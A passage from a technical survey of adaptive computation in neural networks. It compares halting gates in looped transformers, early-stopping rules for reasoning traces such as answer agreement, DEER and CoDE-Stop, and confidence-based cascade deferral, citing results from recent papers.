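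Banino and colleagues compared PonderNet with ACT on the odd-or-even task and found that PonderNet was much less sensitive to its setting, $\lambda_p$, than ACT was to $\tau$. PonderNet failed only with $\lambda_p = 0.9$, where the prior average is about one step. With $\lambda_p = 0.1$, where the prior average is ten steps, it settled on about three. ACT solved the task at only a few values of $\tau$, and its results varied widely between runs. Graves had obtained low average errors across the same range of $\tau$ with a different training set-up, so some of ACT's failures may be due to the set-up Banino and colleagues used. In a harder test, they trained both methods on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect and increased its average to five steps, while ACT did no better than guessing.

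### Predicting whether the answer is correct

Small recursive reasoners solve puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly revising a complete answer. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has about 27 million parameters and revises its answer up to 16 times. The model learns through reinforcement learning to estimate how good its answer would be if it stopped now.

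The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (2025), uses a more direct target. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) explains that the halting output is trained to predict whether the current answer is entirely correct. If $q$ is the halting probability, the penalty is $-\log q$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. For a group of similar answers, the average penalty is lowest when $q$ equals the share that are correct. The halting output therefore measures confidence in the whole answer, and the network can stop once it exceeds 0.5.

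Halting originally served to shorten training. According to *Less is More*, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model ran on average fewer than two rounds per Sudoku training example instead of 16, which left time for more examples, but it always ran all 16 in testing. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) criticises running every round in testing because that ignores the learned stopping rule, and instead applies the rule at various thresholds. In *Think Before You Paint* (2026), a halting output predicts whether another round would help, and using it cut one stage of training from 72 hours to 26.

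Like other rules that stop a network only when its answer is probably correct, this one lets it run to the limit on inputs it can't solve. In *Speed is Confidence*, Dillon (2026) observed this in a modified Tiny Recursive Model, which stopped before round 8 on fewer than 5% of the puzzles it failed.

Dillon's main experiment uses the time of halting to choose between answers. Three separately trained networks each received four rotated versions of a Sudoku, which made 12 parallel copies. The first copy to halt supplied the answer:

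| Method | Puzzles solved | Total rounds over all copies |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 85.5% | up to 16 |
| Average of 12 copies | 91.5% | 192 |
| First of 12 copies to halt | 97.2% | 18.5 |

At least one copy halted in the first round on 86.3% of the puzzles, and 99.2% of these answers were correct. Accuracy fell to 78% on puzzles that took eight rounds or more.

Early halting was therefore good evidence of a correct answer, but the comparison doesn't separate speed from the trained confidence behind it. Averaging ignores the halting output, so a fairer test would run all the copies for the same length of time and return the answer with the highest halting probability. Sudoku is also unusual because a short program can check a completed grid. In another test, Dillon relabelled the digits of 2,037 failed puzzles in eight ways, which left only 217 of the 38,400 test puzzles unsolved. A program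 that checked each grid could have reached about 99.4% without any halting output. Other networks now do better, and in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), groups of five networks gave at most four wrong answers on 422,786 puzzles from the same collection.

### When the halting gate also weights the losses

Looped language models often use a halting gate, a small component that computes PonderNet's stopping probabilities from the hidden state. The model adds up these probabilities loop by loop and stops when the sum passes a threshold, rather than deciding at random whether to stop. With the halting values from the earlier example, the sums are 0.3, 0.58 and 0.748, so a model with a threshold of 0.7 stops after three loops.

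Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that the gate then affects the states it reads. Training multiplies the loss at each loop by the gate's probability for that loop, so the gate determines how much the model learns to answer there. Suppose the loss is 2.0 after the first loop and 0.1 after the last, and the gate gives each a weight of 0.5, for an average loss of 1.05. Training can lower this average by improving the early answer or by moving weight to the last loop. With weights of 0.02 and 0.98, the average falls to 0.138, although neither answer has improved. The early answer now has 1/25 of its former influence on training, so it is likely to stay poor.

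To separate the two roles, the researchers trained looped models with no gate and a fixed weight on each loop. The weights were uniform in one version and geometric in the other, with 0.3 on the first loop, 0.21 on the second and so on, and the remainder on the sixth and final loop. After training, they added a margin rule, which stops the model when the gap between its two highest scores before softmax passes a threshold. They compared this rule with a linear gate and a larger, two-layer gate, each trained together with the model.

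The task was arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts, in expressions with up to ten operations. The table gives the average number of loops needed to reach each accuracy, over three training runs:

| Training weights | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, geometric | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| From gate, geometric prior | Linear gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
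| From gate, geometric prior | Larger gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |
| Fixed, uniform | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| From gate, uniform prior | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| From gate, uniform prior | Larger gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |

Much of the advantage comes from the training rather than the margin rule. With fixed geometric weights, even a static budget reached 95% accuracy in 2.50 loops on average, fewer than either gate needed. Adding the margin rule reduced this to 1.38. When the researchers put 50% or 70% of the weight on the first loop, the later states became worse and accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

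The comparison somewhat favoured the gates, because the researchers selected the best regularisation strength $\beta$ for each gate but used the same margin rule throughout for the fixed weights. The gap was smaller on the odd-or-even task. With uniform weights, a confidence rule and both gates reached 99.6% accuracy, but the confidence rule used 1.30 loops, compared with 1.77 for the linear gate and 2.37 for the larger gate.

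### Freezing the model to find the fault

The gates might have done badly because they were poor at choosing when to stop, or because training with them had produced poor states. To find out which, Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates could choose which loop to stop at but could not change the state or the answer at any loop.

On models trained with fixed weights, the new gates came close to full accuracy after far fewer loops. Such gates can therefore represent a good stopping rule, although they had no clear advantage over the simple confidence rules. On models originally trained with a gate, the new gates did no better than the old ones, so the main fault lies in the states. The original gates assigned harder expressions to later loops, but the answers at those loops were not always accurate.

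Other recent methods also keep the halting part from changing the model. *RecurTrace* (2026) freezes a looped model and fits a single linear layer to predict whether a deeper loop would lower the loss. Compared with a fixed depth on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, it corrected 56 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), which is about reasoning over video, gives a small halting component three measures of confidence and five measures of change since the previous loop. The component's reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a small penalty for each loop. Because the reward depends on the final answer, the component can learn to continue when the next loop will still be wrong but a later one will be right, whereas a rule based only on the next loop would stop too soon.

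### Results on Ouro

Popescu and colleagues also tested the two sizes of Ouro, the looped language model with up to four loops, without retraining them. Ouro's developers had first trained the gate together with the model, then frozen the model and trained the gate to predict whether another loop would reduce the loss. Popescu and colleagues compared this gate with confidence and convergence rules on six benchmarks, using separate data to choose the thresholds and the best rule for each case.

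Neither the gate nor the selected simple rule was consistently better. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the simple rule was more accurate in five and used fewer loops in seven. It did both in three. In another three, the gate used fewer loops and was at least as accurate. Most differences in accuracy were below one percentage point and came from single runs. On MMLU with the larger model, for example, the gate scored 74.4% with 3.33 loops, and a confidence rule scored 74.7% with 3.30.

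No simple rule was best everywhere. In seven of the 12 cases, the selected rule measured the change in the direction of the hidden state. On the arithmetic task, entropy and margin tracked the difficulty of the expressions almost perfectly, but the size of the change in the hidden state tracked it much less reliably.

### Fewer loops and actual speed

A smaller number of loops doesn't reduce running time by the same factor. Popescu and colleagues timed one arithmetic model trained with fixed weights and one trained with a gate:

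| Model and stopping rule | Accuracy | Average loops | Milliseconds per example | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, all loops | 100.0% | 6.00 | 0.066 | 1.00× |
| Fixed weights, confidence | 100.0% | 1.26 | 0.049 | 1.36× |
| Fixed weights, margin | 100.0% | 1.26 | 0.051 | 1.29× |
| Fixed weights, change in prediction | 99.9% | 2.32 | 0.060 | 1.11× |
| Fixed weights, change in state | 99.5% | 5.80 | 0.074 | 0.90× |
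| Gate-trained, all loops | 76.1% | 6.00 | 0.066 | 1.00× |
| Gate-trained, gate | 75.4% | 1.59 | 0.053 | 1.24× |

If the loops took all the time, going from 6 to 1.26 would make the model 4.8 times as fast. The actual speed-up of 1.36 suggests that about two thirds of the original time went on other work, so even skipping every loop would make the model only about 1.5 times as fast. The rule based on change in the state slowed the model down because it rarely stopped early and had to measure the change after each loop. (The gate-trained model in this table is a weak example. Its accuracy was only 76.1% with all six loops, while the best linear gates reached 95%.)

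Loops take up a larger share of the running time in a larger model. For Ouro-1.4B, the researchers estimate that the gate makes the model 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast on four benchmarks, with accuracy 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with all four loops. However, the estimated times are almost exactly proportional to the number of loops, so they are of little use for judging how much time the stopping checks add.

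### Random loop counts in training

A looped model can also be trained to depend less on an exact stopping point. A model trained at one depth may work badly at others. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that running more loops than were used in training helps only within a limited range of depths. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) varied the number of loops during training. They trained small models on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on inputs of 20 to 60 symbols.

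One version always used as many loops as the input had symbols. Another added a random number between −5 and 5. A third, called RL-Halting, drew the number from a PonderNet-style distribution and used reinforcement learning to favour depths with a low loss. The table gives accuracy on the longer inputs, without using the answer key to choose the depth:

| Task | Loops equal to length | Random within 5 of length | RL-Halting |
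|---|---|---|---|
| Add two binary numbers | 14.3% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Process nested brackets | 34.2% | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| List each symbol once | 64.5% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Copy the input | 43.8% | 54.4% | 41.3% |

Training with random loop counts also made the choice of stopping point less important. For models trained on addition with exactly 20 loops, using the answer key to choose the best depth for each problem raised accuracy from 17.8% to 34.2%. For models trained with random counts, it raised accuracy only from 29.6% to 30.9%, so even a perfect stopping rule would have added little.

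The randomness was not essential. When Kuo and colleagues trained on the average loss over the same range of depths, results on addition varied even less between runs, although accuracy was about three points lower. Averaging the loss this way resembles the fixed weighting that worked well for Popescu and colleagues.

RL-Halting complicates their diagnosis. Its halting part also determines which loops receive training, yet it did best on three of the four tasks, so letting a gate influence training is not always harmful. A PonderNet-style gate did much worse on addition. With the best depth chosen from the answer key, it averaged 29.4%, against 45.0% for RL-Halting, and its results varied far more between runs. RL-Halting trains a single sampled depth at full weight, while PonderNet spreads the weight over all depths. This difference may explain the gap, but the experiment doesn't establish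 that.

RL-Halting was not designed to save computation, and it was not always accurate when its results were consistent between runs. On the copying task, its results varied less than those of any other version, but it answered only 41.3% of the longer inputs correctly, 13 percentage points below the models with random loop counts.

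## Stopping a chain of reasoning

Most rules for stopping written reasoning don't need a trained halting component. They interrupt the model, make it answer, and use the result to decide whether to continue. EAT uses only the entropy of a single token, but the rules in this section have the model write a complete provisional answer.

### Drawing a provisional answer

As in the age problem, the program works on a copy of the reasoning, adding a phrase that all but forces the model to answer. In *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by an opening bracket for the result. They write that the exact wording isn't critical.

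At each interruption, the model has to write a provisional answer, and it needs the reasoning so far in memory to do so. If the server keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed, restoring that reasoning takes almost no computation. Otherwise, the model must reread the whole trace so far each time. With $n$ equally spaced interruptions, it reads $(n+1)/2$ times the length of the trace in total. For example, interrupting a trace of 6,400 tokens every 64 tokens makes the model read about 323,000 tokens. Reading a token takes less time than writing one, but the extra work can still cancel the saving from stopping early. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) cites a rule tested by Dong and colleagues that reduced token use by 32% when the server reused its earlier work and increased it by 121% when it didn't.

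Published savings also differ in whether they count the tokens spent on discarded provisional answers. Suppose a rule stops a 4,000-token trace at token 2,000, and the model has written another 600 tokens of provisional answers along the way. The saving is 50% if those 600 tokens are left out and 35% if they are counted.

### Stopping when the answers agree

Fu and colleagues found that a reasoning model wrote a median of 2,700 tokens on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, but could typically give the correct answer after 830. Their rule interrupts the model at regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, and computes the share of the last $w$ answers that match the newest one, $y_k$:

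$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the last five answers are 12, 15, 15, 15 and 15, the share is 0.8. Reasoning stops when the share reaches a threshold. Answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm" don't count as agreement. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues report 11–29% fewer tokens at the same accuracy. They also prove that a long enough run of equal answers matches the answer the full trace would give, but the proof assumes that the model's output eventually settles.

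In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) interrupted a 32-billion-parameter model after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded when its answer stopped changing for good. On factual questions, the answer most often settled near the very start. It typically settled about 80% of the way through on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% of the way through on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024.

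Nobody can tell that an answer has stopped changing for good until the trace has ended. Liu and Wang's rule therefore stops after a fixed number of equal answers in a row, with these results for the same model:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, agreement rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 35.0% | 38.4% | 36.7% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18.3% |
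| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

The rule removed three quarters of the tokens on MATH-500. If answers usually settle 80% of the way through, it must often have stopped too early, when the answers agreed only temporarily.

Liu and Wang also trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activations whether it had settled on its final answer. The training needs no answer key, because the target is the model's own final answer. On MATH-500, this saved 17.2% of the tokens with accuracy at 90.0%, which is a much smaller saving but also a much smaller loss of accuracy.

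### Stopping on confidence at a break

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, check how confident the model is in one provisional answer, without comparing it with earlier ones. Their method, DEER, interrupts only at words such as "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they finish one line of thought and begin to check it or try another. DEER replaces the word with a prompt for the answer. It then takes the probability of the most likely token at each of the answer's $n$ positions and averages them:

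$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max_v\, p_t(v)$$

If $C$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, DEER adds the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise, the model returns to the break and continues reasoning.

DEER shortened the reasoning of four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 31–43% and raised their average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the published version, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) report 19.1–80.1% shorter reasoning across 11 models and 10 benchmarks, with accuracy up by 0.3–5.0%. The individual gains in accuracy are less certain than the savings. In the first version, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 10 points on AIME 2024, or three questions out of 30, and fell by 5 points on AMC 2023, or two questions out of 40.

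The choice of break also affects accuracy and the saving. When Yang and colleagues used "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the same model's average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but the saving fell from 43% to 31%. The reasoning between two occurrences of "Alternatively" was about 3.5 times as long, so each provisional answer followed a more complete line of thought.

Averaging makes $C$ less useful for long answers. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and one decisive token has 0.5, the average is 0.974, which passes a threshold of 0.95. Yang and colleagues noticed this effect in computer programs, where the format nearly determines many of the tokens.

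### A test of 3,520 agreement rules

The original studies used different models, settings and ways of counting tokens. Mo and colleagues compared both kinds of rule on the same reasoning. They generated one full trace per problem, cut copies of it at many points, and drew provisional answers from those copies. A stopping rule could therefore change where a trace ended but not what the model had written.

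The experiments covered 18 combinations of two models (with 7 and 8 billion parameters), three sets of competition problems (MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024) and three random seeds. The 3,520 agreement rules varied in how many recent answers they compared (1 to 30), what share had to match (60%, 80% or all), how often they interrupted the model and how early they could stop it. Some also rejected answers in the wrong format or with signs of doubt.

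Before the evaluation, the researchers fixed three pairs of limits on lost accuracy and saved tokens. A rule also had to save tokens in at least 80% of the combinations, or 70% for the loosest pair. Savings included the cost of writing provisional answers but not of rereading the trace. The last two columns show the smallest accuracy loss at which any agreement rule reached the required saving, and DEER's results:

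| Limits | Largest loss allowed | Saving required | Loss of best agreement rule | DEER: loss and saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 1.0 points | 10% | 2.7 points | 0.33 points, 28.2% |
| Middle | 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | 1.03 points, 29.6% |
| Loosest | 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.75 points, 31.9% |

No agreement rule met any of the three pairs of limits, while DEER met all three. Only 40 agreement rules kept the loss within one point, and none of them saved more than 0.2% of the tokens.

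How badly the agreement rules failed depends partly on how the results are averaged. Each combination had equal weight, although this judgement used only six AIME problems. One extra mistake in one AIME combination lowers the overall average by 0.93 points, nearly all the loss that the strictest limits allow. When Mo and colleagues weighted all problems equally, the agreement rules still failed, but the best one with an acceptable loss saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. DEER's result came from the same noisy average, but DEER passed again on held-out problems and with two new models, so its success is unlikely to be luck.

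An agreement rule can look good on one set of problems by chance. On the training problems, 478 rules met the strictest limits, but none of them did on the second set, which the researchers used for selection.

Mo and colleagues also ran the single-trace version of Fu and colleagues' method at its released default, which stops after three equal answers without signs of doubt. It saved 77–90% of the tokens but lost 56 to 70 points of accuracy. Even the mildest setting they tested, eight equal answers, lost 31.6 points. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method on three models in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* and got less extreme results. Accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points, while token use ranged from 37% less than full reasoning to 5% more. Neither reproduction matched the originally reported saving at equal accuracy, so anyone adopting the method has reason to test its settings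 on their own model and problems first.

### Why agreement can come too early

A model prompted for an answer partway through its reasoning will give one whether or not it has reached a result. In a geometry example from Mo and colleagues, the correct answer is −24/25. The model was interrupted every 64 tokens and answered 0 to the first 27 prompts, over nearly half of the trace, before eventually finding the correct answer. A rule that stops after 24 identical answers would have returned 0. In another problem, the task was to find what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. The model answered "D" from token 384 to token 1,600, although the question had no lettered options, and gave the correct answer, 1/8, only at the last interruption.

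To test how much such answers depend on the prompt, the researchers used two different phrases to ask for each provisional answer at the same point in the trace. The two phrases produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of each trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither phrase was clearly better, since their overall accuracy differed by only 0.9 points. The wording therefore matters a good deal early on, when agreement rules often stop the reasoning. In half the traces, three equal answers in a row first appeared within the first tenth.

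Two annotators also examined all 134 wrong answers that an agreement rule had stopped on in an exploratory run. In 56.7%, the model had not yet settled on an answer. Another 18.7% were formatting errors, like the letter "D", and only 24.6% were wrong answers that the model had settled on. The run used a short window of answers and cut the reasoning off at 3,072 tokens. Both choices make unsettled answers more likely, so stricter rules may have a different mix of errors.

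Requiring more answers to match before stopping makes these errors rarer but also reduces the saving. The following figures cover all 3,420 traces from the two models. An abandoned answer is one that differs from the finished trace's final answer.

| Equal answers required | Stops on an abandoned answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
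| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

When the rule required 12 equal answers, it stopped 216 times on an answer that the model later changed. In 155 of these cases, the rule returned a wrong answer that the model would have corrected. In 45, the model would have switched to another wrong answer, and in 16, the rule kept a correct answer that the model would have replaced with a wrong one.

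Some imbalance is expected, because about 93% of the finished traces ended with a correct answer, and stopping those early could only lose correct answers. Other traces reached the length limit before finishing. If these count as wrong, stopping early gains 57 correct answers instead of 16, but it still loses 155, which lowers accuracy over all the traces by about 2.9 percentage points.

Unlike independently sampled answers, the provisional answers from a single trace all depend on the same earlier text, so they can repeat the same mistake.

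### What to measure and where to measure it

DEER differs from the agreement rules in two ways. It measures confidence instead of agreement, and it interrupts the model at breaks in the reasoning instead of following a schedule set by the agreement rule. Mo and colleagues tested all four combinations on 659 problems with at least one break:

| Signal | Where measured | Largest saving with at most 1 point lost | Accuracy change at 10% saving | Accuracy change at 20% saving |
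|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Agreement schedule | 0.2% | −2.7 points | −6.2 points |
| Agreement | Breaks | 3.9% | −3.8 points | −10.2 points |
| Confidence | Agreement schedule | 13.9% | +0.7 points | −3.1 points |
| Confidence | Breaks | 28.3% | +0.1 points | +0.1 points |

Using confidence instead of agreement improved accuracy at both levels of saving, wherever the measurements were taken. Moving the measurements to breaks in the reasoning made agreement rules less accurate at the same saving, but it reduced the computation spent on interruptions. The densest schedule required 61.8 provisional answers per problem, compared with 8.6 for DEER.

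Confidence alone failed the test, meeting none of the three pairs of limits on the agreement schedule. It came close to meeting the strictest pair, but saved tokens in only 14 of the 18 combinations, one short of the minimum.

These results apply to competition mathematics with short, checkable answers, where agreement was the only stopping signal. The rules also used a single phrase to ask for the answer. Larger models may settle on an answer earlier. With a 32-billion-parameter model, a few agreement rules met the two looser pairs of limits on the test problems, but no one could have identified those rules beforehand from the selection data.

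### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

Agreement may still be useful as a second check. Min and colleagues' PUMA prompts for a provisional answer only when the latest step of reasoning adds little to the one before. A small language model turns each step into a vector, and PUMA compares the directions of successive vectors. The researchers trained this detector on examples of progress and repetition, because a step can share most of its words with the previous one and still move the solution forward, or repeat an earlier check in new words.

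If the cosine similarity of two successive steps exceeds 0.35, PUMA marks the second as repetitive and draws a provisional answer. It stops only if three conditions hold:

- The model's confidence in this answer exceeds 0.98.
- The model gives the same answer at the next repetitive step.
- Its confidence there is at most 0.03 lower.

A separate rule can end long traces that repeat themselves but do not meet these conditions. It applies after 50 steps and requires an earlier provisional answer with a confidence of about 0.8 or more.

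Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens on average than full reasoning. The paper also reports slightly higher accuracy, but this gain depends on small test sets. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%, mostly because of a 10-point gain on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points for all three models with detailed results. These losses are far smaller than the 23 to 59 points of average accuracy that Liu and Wang's agreement rule lost in the same comparison.

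### Giving up when confidence doesn't improve

DEER can't stop a trace in which the model never becomes confident, and every failed check adds tokens. Min and colleagues found that DEER used more than four times as many tokens as full reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GPQA-Diamond.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that reasoning traces with correct answers averaged 12,000 tokens, while those with wrong answers averaged more than 25,000. Confidence on the wrong traces often fluctuated without lasting improvement. Their method, CoDE-Stop, therefore ends the reasoning when confidence reaches a threshold, which starts at 0.9 and soon rises, or when a score for lack of progress is high.

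Let $c_i$ be the confidence at check $i$ and $T_i$ the number of tokens written by then. At check $k$, the score is

$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = 1 + \log\frac{T_k}{T_i}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if $2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$ and 0 otherwise. The expression $2c_i - c_{i-1}$ is the confidence the next check would show if the last change repeated itself. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.7, which adds nothing to the score. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives 0.5, which counts as a bad check.

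The weights make early bad checks count more, and they grow as the trace gets longer. A bad check at token 1,000 has a weight of 2.4 by token 4,000 and 3.8 by token 16,000, so the score can reach its limit even if no further checks are bad. This makes CoDE-Stop partly a length limit. When Hosseini and colleagues removed the effect of length by rescaling the weights to add up to one, almost all of the saving disappeared. Adding a plain limit of 40 steps to DEER also shortened wrong traces, but CoDE-Stop shortened them more at the same accuracy, so length was not the only useful signal.

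CoDE-Stop used 25–50% fewer tokens than full reasoning, even counting those spent on provisional answers. Unlike DEER, it can also stop early on futile inputs. However, the researchers scaled the limit on $D_k$ to the average reasoning length on each benchmark. A service that receives both easy and hard questions would have to estimate a suitable length for each question.

### High confidence in wrong answers

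DEER did well in Mo and colleagues' test only with a very high threshold. It met the strictest limits at 0.995, but lost 5.9 points of accuracy at 0.95, a value that had worked well for Yang and colleagues, and 11.4 points at 0.90. The two teams' versions of DEER differed slightly, since Mo and colleagues returned the provisional answer instead of letting the model write a conclusion.

A fixed threshold can also become less reliable as a trace gets longer. *GLOBE* (2026) tested confidence at words such as "Wait" and found that the share of correct answers among those that passed the confidence test fell from 78% to 45% after 800 tokens, while average confidence across all provisional answers stayed near 0.80. Selection probably explains part of the fall, because easy questions tend to finish sooner and leave the hard ones. But confidence also rises within individual traces that end in a wrong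 answer. Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence separated right from wrong traces better in the early steps than in the later ones.

The same problem appears in *SanSi* (2026), where a looped model chooses among given options over eight loops. Wrong answers that never changed ended with an average confidence of 0.782, slightly higher than the 0.763 for right answers that replaced an earlier choice. No stopping rule based on confidence or agreement beat a static budget at any setting tested.

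Stopping on a single confident reading can lower accuracy in written reasoning too. On four sets of hard mathematics problems, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) reports 44% accuracy when the model stops based on confidence at one step, compared with 55% for full reasoning.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined a safeguard that DEER uses for Qwen3 models, which tend to be overconfident. DEER stops these models only if they are confident in a provisional answer and also write their end-of-thinking marker after it. On MATH-500, using confidence alone gave lower accuracy than using the marker alone or both together.

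Xiang and colleagues' own method asks the model whether its reasoning is sufficient. At breaks in the reasoning at least 64 tokens apart, it puts the question and the reasoning so far into a new prompt and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The reasoning stops only if the score is 100. For three Qwen3 models, this shortened the reasoning by 28.9–34.9%, while average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. Asking for the score within the reasoning itself, rather than in a new prompt, gave lower accuracy and longer reasoning. Because the method doesn't need a short provisional answer, it also works for programming tasks, where it cut the length of the reasoning by more than half with a small loss of accuracy.

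Fewer tokens did not always mean faster answers in these tests. On MATH-500, DEER wrote about 40% fewer tokens than full reasoning but took longer, at 4.2 seconds per question compared with 3.1. The self-scoring method took 1.9 seconds. Xiang and colleagues attribute DEER's slower time partly to a program that made all questions in a batch wait before checking any of them. Yang and colleagues, who ran DEER without special serving software, measured response times 43–47% shorter than with full reasoning.

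## Checking whether the signal separates good stops from bad ones

A signal can accurately predict whether the current answer is correct and still be a poor guide to stopping, because the right decision also depends on the answer the rest of the network would produce. A developer can check both answers by running the full network on labelled data.

### The ideal decision

Consider a network with two exits. For a particular input, let $a_1$ be the probability that the first exit's answer is right and $a_2$ the probability that the last exit's answer is right. Let $c$ be the cost of continuing, in units of errors. With $c = 0.05$, avoiding one error is worth 20 runs of the remaining layers. Stopping has an expected cost of $1-a_1$ and continuing has an expected cost of $1-a_2+c$, so the network should continue when

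$$a_2 - a_1 > c$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is optimal for cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a separate, larger one. The same reasoning applies to the exits of a single network.

The gain on the left combines two effects. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, write it as corrections minus regressions:

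$$a_2 - a_1 = P(\text{wrong, then right}) - P(\text{right, then wrong})$$

When more computation changes a network's answers, a large share of the changes can be for the worse. In *LEV*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to choose among given options. On one benchmark, the second loop of their 2.6-billion-parameter model changed 20.4% of the answers from wrong to right and 8.6% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about 12 percentage points.

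With more than two exits, the ideal rule picks the exit with the lowest sum of error probability and compute penalty. A rule that looks only one exit ahead can stop too soon. Suppose the probability of a right answer is 60% at the first exit, 61% at the second and 90% at the third, and each further exit adds a penalty of 0.05. Continuing from the first exit to the second gains only 0.01, which is less than the penalty, but continuing to the third gains 0.30 for a total penalty of 0.10.

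### When a confidence threshold is enough

The ideal rule needs $a_2$, which nobody can observe before running the rest of the network. A confidence rule uses only an estimate of $a_1$. Whether that estimate is enough depends on how $a_2$ varies across inputs.

The simplest case is Chow's rule (1970), for classifiers that may decline to answer. If declining incurs a loss of $c$ and a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, the classifier should answer only when its top probability exceeds $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where the threshold is 0.8 and the classifier should answer whether its top probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Chow's rule is the ideal rule with $a_2 = 1$, as if a perfect expert took over every input the classifier declined.

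The later answer doesn't have to be perfect. If $a_2$ is 0.9 for every input, the threshold simply falls to $0.9-c$. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that thresholds on the true $a_1$ give the same curve of accuracy against computation as the ideal rule if ranking the inputs by $a_1$ gives the same order as ranking them by $a_1 - a_2$. In other words, the inputs with the least reliable first answers must also be the ones that gain most from continuing. The table shows three inputs for which this is true, and then what happens if the later layers can't help with the third:

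| Input | Right at first exit | Right at last exit | Gain | Right at last exit if C is futile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

A confidence rule continues on C first in both cases. In the second case, that computation achieves nothing.

Jitkrittum and colleagues created three situations of this kind with image classifiers:

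- The larger model was a specialist, trained on dogs and only a few per cent of the other pictures. Low confidence in the small model sent it many pictures without dogs, on which it did worse than the small model.
- Some classes of CIFAR-100 had random labels in training. Neither model could do better than chance on them, but the small model's low confidence sent them on anyway.
- Some classes had a tenth as many training pictures as others. The larger model coped better with these rare classes, and confidence didn't take this into account.

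In all three, the researchers got better results by training a small network to predict the difference in correctness between the two models from the first model's probabilities. With two ordinary, generally trained models, this network was little or no better than confidence. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and one version of the small network overfit, doing well on its training data but not on new pictures.

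The exits of one network are rarely specialists. The random labels are a closer match to an early-exit network, because they create inputs that neither model can get right, much like the network's futile inputs.

### An example with 1,000 inputs

Suppose the first exit is right on 700 of 1,000 inputs. Later exits correct 200 of the others and spoil none of the 700. The last 100 are futile. If reaching the first exit takes one unit of computation and running the whole network takes four, the results are:

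| Rule | Inputs that continue | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop at the first exit | 0 | 70% | 1,000 |
| Continue if the first answer is wrong | 300 | 90% | 1,900 |
| Ideal rule | 200 | 90% | 1,600 |
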